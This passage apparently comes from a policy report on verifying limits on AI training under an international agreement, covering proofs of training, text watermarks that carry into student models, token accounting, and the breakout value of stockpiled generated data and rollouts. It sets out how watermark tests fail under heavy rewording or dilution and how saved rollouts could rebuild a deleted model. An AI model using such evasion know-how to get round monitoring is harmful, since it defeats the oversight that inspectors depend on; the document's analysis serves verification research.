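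*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that each step with such an adapter took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove for passages of 2,048 tokens. If a step covered one passage, a single proving machine would need 2.6 to 4.8 years for the small corpus. The paper's survey of earlier work includes unrelated research on Wi-Fi sensing and keystroke eavesdropping, so other researchers should confirm its figures before anyone relies on them.

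Checking a random sample of steps takes less work than checking every step. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes systems in which the verifier picks the parts of a run that the developer must prove. If the developer used undeclared data in 1% of the steps, a check of 300 random steps would have a 95% chance of including at least one that used it.

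Proofs for the largest models are further off. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose that a developer commit to a training plan in advance and to intermediate results as the run proceeds, while inspectors observe the traffic between machines. They estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and would slow training by less than 10%. They list thirteen unsolved problems.

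Even a perfect proof that a training run used a certain file would not show where the file came from, because the developer could have labelled generated text as human writing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the provenance of training data among what parties can verify now or soon. That seems reasonable for a developer who wants to prove an honest claim about a declared run. It is too optimistic for the small student, which a developer could train on 16 unmonitored chips without declaring anything.

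For declared runs, an AI system might detect generated text that somebody had reworded. Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI models could examine sensitive records and release only a harmless result. A model used this way could read both the training file and the operator's archive on secure computers, then report only whether they contained the same material. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 this kind of system might take one to four years. They warned that a model capable enough for the work might not be trustworthy, and it would have to resist text written to manipulate it.

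### Watermarks in text

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider puts into a model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather in which the next word could equally well be "overcast" or "grey". The model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, that number comes from a secret key and the few preceding words, so anyone with the key can later check whether the word choices fit the key.

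In one common watermarking scheme, the key gives every token a number R between 0 and 1. If the model assigns a token probability p, the server picks the token with the highest value of R^(1/p). Over many contexts, each token still appears as often as the model's probabilities imply. To test a text, the detector computes R for each token and adds up −ln(1 − R). Unmarked text of 1,000 tokens scores about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. If the model's uncertainty (its entropy) averages 0.5 per token, marked text should score at least about 1,320, which is ten standard deviations higher.

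Watermarks are already in wide use. Since August 2, 2026, providers that serve the EU have had to mark AI-generated content, and Anthropic says about 190 organisations have signed the code of practice. Claude's watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, covers API output worldwide but did not at first cover older models, according to the United Nations University. It is weaker in short passages, factual statements and code, where the model has less choice of words. It also does not identify the customer. Most people cannot test for it because the AI companies control the keys and detectors, as Stellman explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026).

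Inspectors with the watermark key could scan a declared training file for generated text that a developer had passed off as human-written. Sander and colleagues detected 63.3% of marked answers in a test across five languages, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That is too unreliable to judge a single passage but accurate enough to judge a dataset. In a random sample of 100,000 passages, the detector would flag about 100 if none were marked and about 730 if 1% were. Since the web now contains marked text too, inspectors would have to compare the result with ordinary web data from the same period.

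### Watermarks that pass to the student

A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the watermark's bias toward certain tokens, which researchers call radioactivity. Sander and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter teacher model to write solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained a 3-billion-parameter student on the roughly 2,000 to 2,400 that passed their filters. They gave the student the beginning of each solution and checked whether the next token it predicted was one that the watermark key favoured. The test detected all three watermarks they tried, including SynthID, with very high statistical significance. The watermarks did not noticeably reduce what the student learned.

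This test needs the student model and the marked solutions, which inspectors might not have. It can also produce false positives with some watermarks. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that the test is valid only when the watermark acts on each token separately. For WaterMax, a scheme that generates several versions of a text and selects among them, the test put the odds of getting such a result by chance at one in a million, when a sound test should have found nothing.

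Chang and colleagues, from Meta, developed a test that needs only the suspect model's answers. They asked the suspect 1,900 questions and calculated how a small "probe" model's weights would have to change to make its answers more likely. They did the same for text that the teacher wrote with the real key and with 999 decoy keys, and removed the changes that unmarked models have in common. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the real key would fit the suspect better than every decoy by luck.

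In a test on 1,200 student models with up to 8.2 billion parameters, the new method detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. Most of the student models that the new method missed had failed to learn the mathematics, so they would matter less to an agreement.

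Several conditions limit the test:

- **Share of marked data.** When 10% or less of the training examples carried the mark, the test did no better than chance. It detected more than 90% of students once the share reached 75%.
- **Subject.** The students had learned mathematics, and questions about code or general conversation usually revealed nothing. Inspectors would have to guess which skill the developer had copied.
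- **Rewriting.** Light rewording of the training text left most students detectable, but heavier rewording hid nearly all of them without making them worse at mathematics.
- **Later training.** Reinforcement learning left the mark in place. Further training on ordinary text weakened it in the answers, sometimes completely.

The test suits the case of a developer who post-trains a model on the small corpus alone, because all the training text would be marked. If the same ten billion tokens were mixed into ten trillion others, they would make up 0.1% of the data, far below the level at which the test failed. However, Chang and colleagues varied the share within a fixed set of 1,900 examples, so the test might detect a much larger number of marked examples at a lower share. An advantage of the failure at low shares is that a model that has absorbed a little marked text from the web is unlikely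 to look like a deliberate copy.

Testing many models could produce false accusations, even with a low false-positive rate. Suppose ten models in 1,000 are unlawful students. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test would catch about eight of them with the easier watermark and wrongly accuse about one honest developer. At 1%, it would catch about nine and wrongly accuse about ten. A government might want a false-positive rate of one in a million before it accused a rival, which would require about a million decoy keys.

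### Other marks and altered outputs

A watermark can be placed in a model's behavior as well as in its word choice. *Asking Back* (2026) tests one in the way a model interacts with its user. The watermark passed from a 70-billion-parameter teacher to students from other model families, and on one measure it appeared in 32% of a student's answers and 17.8% of the teacher's. Rewording sentences may not remove this kind of watermark, but a developer who noticed it could filter it out.

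A teacher model can mark a student model even without supplying any text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's answers, yet the student picked up a detectable mark in the form of its answers and in its way of solving problems. Further training did not erase the mark, though deliberate removal weakened it. Such a mark would be useful for an agreement because a developer may use a permitted model as a grader and keep none of its writing.

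Some traces appear without anyone planting them. Models use certain words and phrases unusually often, and commercial detectors use these patterns to recognise AI writing without a key. Researchers also use behavioural probes, which are sets of questions that show which family a model most resembles. Dataset inference tests whether a suspect model seems to have learned a dataset's private contents, so it requires the dataset but no watermark. These methods may help investigators decide where to look, but they are weaker evidence for an accusation. Akgül and colleagues cite work showing that such tests cannot reliably confirm or rule out that a model trained on a particular record.

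A provider may prefer to make its outputs less useful for training a student model, by withholding reasoning traces, rewriting them or choosing tokens that make poor training data. According to Chang and colleagues, these defences tend to make the service worse for honest customers, and withholding traces has not stopped distillation. Other researchers have extracted hidden traces and recovered much of their value by expanding short summaries. A more basic weakness for an agreement is that a provider generating data from its own model could switch the defences off.

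### Tracing with and without the generator's help

Most of this evidence depends on the company that ran the model, which may itself be the suspect under an agreement.

| Evidence | Whose cooperation it needs | What inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Volume reports | The generator's | Large changes in declared use |
| Traffic hashes | The generator's, to keep the text | Which exact text crossed the boundary |
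| Token balance | The generator's, plus independent meters | Whether a lot of text was written but not delivered |
| Proofs of training | The trainer's | Whether a declared run used the declared files |
| Watermarks | The generator's, to apply the mark and supply the key | Which model wrote much of a file or taught a student |
| Style detectors and behavioural probes | Nobody's, if inspectors can get the text or query the model | Which files or models deserve a closer look |

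Negotiators could make watermarks less dependent on operators' goodwill. Each operator would deposit its watermark key on jointly controlled computers when it registered a model, so that the other side could test for the watermark without learning the key. The code that applies the watermark would be part of the declared model, and replay would reveal any server running without it. An operator could also use separate keys for customers and internal work, so that if a student model showed the internal watermark, its developer could not blame a customer for the data.

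Deposited watermark keys would cover only monitored machines. Anyone can run an openly released model without a watermark, and a developer could reword watermarked text on a small cluster that inspectors never see. The keys would therefore be most useful against a developer who trained directly on a monitored model's output, or who had not expected an inspection.

### A trial of token accounts

Nobody has shown how closely an outsider could balance the tokens at a working data centre. A provider could test this with ten groups of 1,000 chips, each serving real customers behind its own gateway. Each group would generate about 3.2 trillion tokens in 30 days at the speed assumed earlier, so the small corpus would be 0.3% of its output.

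For the first 30 days, nobody would hide anything, and an accounting team would measure the normal gap for each group. Over the next 30 days, a second team would secretly choose five groups and have each write the small corpus at a steady pace and save it on an internal drive. The accounting team would then have to name the five groups using the chips' power and running time, the gateway records and the operator's declared logs. A random guess would have one chance in 252 of being right.

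The team would probably need daily errors of about half a percent or less to succeed. Random errors of that size would mostly average out over a month, but an error that changed halfway through could look like a hidden corpus. The provider should therefore update its software and introduce a new model during the second month, as it normally would.

If the team failed at 0.3%, the provider could repeat the trial with hidden jobs of 3% and then 30%. Success at 0.3% would justify monthly token accounts for every large data centre. If the team could find only the 30% jobs, inspectors could use the accounts to detect little except a large corpus made with heavy selection, and would do better to examine training files and deposited keys.

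## What a stockpile would be worth if the agreement ended

A country could obey every limit on training, save the best text its permitted models generated, and train on it as soon as the agreement lapsed. Other governments might learn about the stockpile only when the new model appeared, and would have less time to respond than they had expected.

Arms-control specialists use "breakout time" to mean the time between a party's decision to leave or break an agreement and its reaching the forbidden capability. A stockpile is worth the breakout time it saves. If a party could generate the same data in a day after leaving, having it in advance saves at most a day.

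### Hours or months

Suppose the party has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and gets 10% of that when generating text. The 40-billion-parameter teacher needs 8 × 10²³ FLOP to write the large corpus of ten trillion tokens, so:

- time saved ≈ (outputs generated per one kept × 8 × 10²³) ÷ (chips × 10¹⁴) seconds

If the party keeps every output, this comes to about 22 hours. It rises to nine days if the party keeps one output in ten, and to 93 days if it keeps one in a hundred. The small corpus of ten billion tokens takes 80 seconds, or a little over two hours if the party keeps one output in a hundred.

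The party would still have to train the large student, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' peak speed, and that it runs at half that peak. Each chip then performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so the same 100,000 chips would finish in about 17 hours. An unfiltered stockpile would therefore cut breakout time from 39 hours to 17, and a heavily filtered one would cut it from about three months to 17 hours.

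A stockpile's value depends on how fast other governments can react. Under the MIRI draft, a party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A party that needs no filtering could finish training within those five days, with or without a stockpile. If the party needed heavy filtering, other governments would normally have three months to act, and a stockpile would remove nearly all of that time. Daley (2026) similarly argues in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors who discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provide information but no warning.

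These figures probably overstate the saving. A departing party would also have to test its software and convert its machines from serving to training. If that took a week and the chips could generate text in the meantime, the unfiltered stockpile would save nothing. A party with no stockpile could also filter less and accept a somewhat worse model.

### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as above, with every output kept unless the row says otherwise.

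| Assumption | Smaller saving | Larger saving |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs generated per one kept | 1: 22 hours | 100: 93 days |
| Chips available after leaving | 1 million: 2.2 hours | 1,000: 93 days |
| Teacher's active parameters | 1.7 billion: 57 minutes | 200 billion: 4.6 days |
| Share of peak speed | 40%: 5.6 hours | 5%: 1.9 days |
| Tokens kept | 10 billion: 80 seconds | 30 trillion: 2.8 days |

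For a party that keeps its data centres, the selection ratio matters most. It is also the number inspectors are least able to check.

The number of chips matters just as much if the party loses most of them. With only 1,000 chips left, perhaps in a hidden cluster, the party would need 25 years to write the large corpus if it kept one output in a hundred, but only about ten weeks to train the large student on it. Before the agreement ended, 100,000 declared chips could have written that corpus in three months of permitted inference, and the party could still use the corpus after losing those chips.

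Removing or disabling a state's hardware when it withdraws from an agreement would not affect the training data it has stored. Article XV of the MIRI draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before it withdraws. During that time, it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues also suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. The notice period could help a party build a stockpile, because 100,000 chips could generate almost four heavily filtered corpora in 12 months. An agreement could prevent this by making the state give up its chips at the start of the notice period, or by restricting bulk generation until they are gone.

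### Work that more chips cannot speed up

Some data takes a long time to produce however many chips a party has. The small corpus contains two million examples, and the chips could generate all the text in 80 seconds. But if a specialist needed ten minutes to judge each example, a thousand specialists working 40 hours a week would need more than eight weeks. If an agent's task is a week-long software project, extra chips can run more projects at once but cannot finish any of them sooner. Physical experiments can take months.

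A stockpile of such data could save even a party with a million chips weeks or months. The most valuable part may be the tasks, the human judgements and the programs that check answers. With these, a party could have a newer model attempt the same tasks in hours.

### Better teachers and older text

Stored answers lose value when better teachers appear. MiniMax seems to have thought so when it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the launch. Patel and Han's measurements of the gains from better pre-training data give a rough idea of the rate. Efficiency rose twelvefold over six years, or about 1.5-fold a year, so a developer using five-year-old data would need about eight times as much training compute for the same result. For the large student, that would add about five days to the 17 hours. The delay would cancel the benefit of an unfiltered stockpile, but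 only a small part of the three months that a heavily filtered one saves.

Generated text may lose value faster or slower than web text, but the bigger uncertainty is how much teacher models would improve during an agreement. If the agreement stopped new training, the best permitted teacher after five years might be the same model as at the start, and its old answers would be as good as its new ones. A stockpile would therefore keep more of its value under an agreement that effectively stopped training than under one that let models improve slowly.

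### Stale rollouts

Reinforcement learning normally uses fresh rollouts, because as the model changes, old rollouts look less like what it would now write. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, measured the effect by changing how many times they updated a model before generating new rollouts. Four updates are typical. When they raised the number to 1,024, the average score on five mathematics tests fell by 4 to 9 points for all five models. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy also fell for every algorithm tested as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16.

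Tian and colleagues traced the damage to wrong answers. Repeated updates make the model less and less likely to write these answers, until it would almost never produce even their opening words. Training on the rest of such an answer then disrupts the model. When the team dropped such answers from training and loosened the usual limit on the size of updates, four of the five models did at least as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

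One of their runs closely resembles training on a stockpile. A 7-billion-parameter model generated all its rollouts before training began, then trained on them for 4,096 updates. It scored 45.7%, compared with 48.0% when it generated new rollouts at four points and 47.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning, which generated new rollouts 1,024 times. So a party could store a permitted model's rollouts, run reinforcement learning on them years later, and lose only about two points. In the main experiments with this method, generation took between 26% and 68% of the total time, which is roughly what a stockpile would save. These were small models trained on mathematics, and each reported score comes from the run's best checkpoint, as measured on the same tests.

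Saved rollouts can be even more useful if they come from a model that reinforcement learning has already improved. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every attempt from a run of 1,000 steps and tried to repeat the run from the same starting model. When they applied the original updates to the saved attempts, accuracy on a mathematics test fell almost to zero within 100 steps. They explain this with a formula for what each update tries to increase:

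- w × p × [−KL(π⁺ ‖ π̂) + KL(π ‖ π̂)]

Here π is the model that wrote the attempts, π⁺ stands for only its correct attempts, and π̂ is the model now in training. The share of correct attempts is p, and w is a weight that depends on the algorithm. KL measures how far apart two models' probabilities are. The π⁺ term pulls the new model towards correct answers, while the other term pushes it away from π. That push is zero while the two models are identical, but tiny rounding differences separate them, and the push then widens the gap.

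Sheng and colleagues' remedy was simpler than reinforcement learning. They trained the starting model to predict the saved attempts, both right and wrong, as ordinary text in their original order. On four tests, its scores stayed within about one point of the original run's on average. The order made a large difference. When the newest attempts came first, accuracy on one test rose from 57% to 70% in 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as training moved on to older ones.

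A model with 1.7 billion parameters needed only the last of the 1,000 batches to come within a point of the final scores on three tests. That batch held 4,096 attempts, which would take up about 80 megabytes if each were 5,000 tokens long. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches. The experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

A stockpile matters most for models trained before an agreement. If the parties agreed to delete a dangerous model's weights, a developer who kept the last few batches of rollouts might be able to rebuild much of the model's ability without repeating the reinforcement learning. Unselected text from a permitted model is less worrying, because a copy of that model can already produce the same kind of text.

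### Uranium and reserve warheads

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the nuclear agreement with Iran, directly limited the country's stockpile of enriched uranium. For 15 years, Iran had to keep the stockpile below 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67%. It had to sell any excess abroad in return for natural uranium, or dilute it to the natural level. Iran could continue its enrichment research, but only in a way that did not accumulate enriched uranium.

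The cap was one of several measures meant to lengthen breakout time, which for Iran was the time needed to produce enough material for one weapon. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021) puts this at two to three months before the negotiations and 12 months under the agreement. By December 2020, after the United States had left and Iran had begun to exceed the limits, breakout time had fallen to three or four months.

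A cap on tokens would be harder to design than the uranium cap. The uranium cap limited both the amount and the enrichment, because much of the work needed to make weapons material has already been done once uranium is enriched. For generated text, the closest equivalent to enrichment is the selection ratio, which cannot be determined by counting tokens.

Inspectors can lose track of even a physical stockpile. Iran removed monitoring equipment in June 2022, and the IAEA (2025) reported that it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had. By the agency's count, Iran's stockpile included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, but in February 2026 the agency could not say where the enriched uranium was, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. In November, inspectors had still not returned to the sites that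 Israel and the United States bombed in 2025 (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Its text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, allowed each side 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers but did not limit warheads in storage. It limited launchers to 800, including those not in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the limit on unused launchers was meant to prevent a rapid breakout.

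An agreement that limits training and ignores stored data would follow the same logic, with chips in place of launchers. New START gives this approach some support, because the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. But when the treaty expired in February 2026, the stored warheads became a main source of concern. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded as many of them as possible. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, warned that Russia could quickly pull ahead in loading warheads (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did (Isachenkov (2026), *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear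 arms limits*).

The United States could load warheads onto its bombers within days or weeks, but loading its submarines would take many months because they have to return to port in turn. By contrast, a party could copy the large corpus to a training cluster in hours, so an agreement that tolerated stored data would depend even more on controlling the chips.

### Deletion, escrow and retention limits

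Inspectors can watch a party delete a file, but they cannot confirm that no copy remains. Deletion also gains little time if the party still has the teacher model and its chips, since it could rewrite an unfiltered corpus in a day. Requiring deletion would make more sense for data that is slow to replace, such as expert judgements and the last rollouts from a banned model, but these files can be small and therefore easy to hide.

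Escrow would let a party keep valuable data without being able to use it alone. The agreement with Iran did something similar with surplus centrifuges, which went into storage under continuous IAEA monitoring. For data, a secure computer could encrypt the file and split the key between two governments, so that neither could read it without the other. If either government destroyed its part of the key, the file would be permanently unreadable. But this works only if nobody copied the data before it was encrypted. Escrow might suit the traffic archive that Cankaya's replay system needs, if the secure computers encrypted each record as it arrived. It would not work for a corpus that already existed when the agreement began, or for answers already sent to customers.

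A retention limit would require parties to delete generated data after a set period, much as Iran could do enrichment research but not accumulate enriched uranium. If the period were 30 days, a party could lawfully hold no more than 30 days of its own generated data, which would save it at most about 30 days of chip time if it kept the same chips. Negotiators would not have to measure tokens or selection ratios. But companies would need exemptions for documents, software and other work that customers want to keep, and a party could hide a training corpus among the exempt files.

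Enforcement would depend mostly on whistleblowers. The MIRI draft protects those who report false declarations, cancels confidentiality contracts that would silence them, and offers them asylum. Its challenge inspections would be less useful because the host country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, but someone could still send the text out over the network.

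### A short pause

Stockpiles matter more in a short pause, because the time they save is a larger share of it. A stockpile that saved three months would undo half of a six-month pause but only 5% of a five-year one. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough to make superintelligence safe, so they want an agreement that could last for decades.

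Defenders of a short pause can reply that a stockpile does not undo the safety research, security improvements or new laws completed during it. If both sides saved data, neither would necessarily gain an advantage. However, both might train much better models as soon as the pause ended, which would leave evaluators less time to study each one.

Negotiators could reduce that risk by ending the pause in stages. If they doubled the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP every six months, it would reach 4 × 10²⁴ after a year and 8 × 10²⁴ after 18 months. Training the large student, which needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would therefore remain illegal for those 18 months, however good the stored data was. Inspectors would still have to approve each large run and could examine the data before training began. A staged ending would work only while the parties stayed in the agreement, so it would help with a planned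 ending but not a sudden withdrawal.
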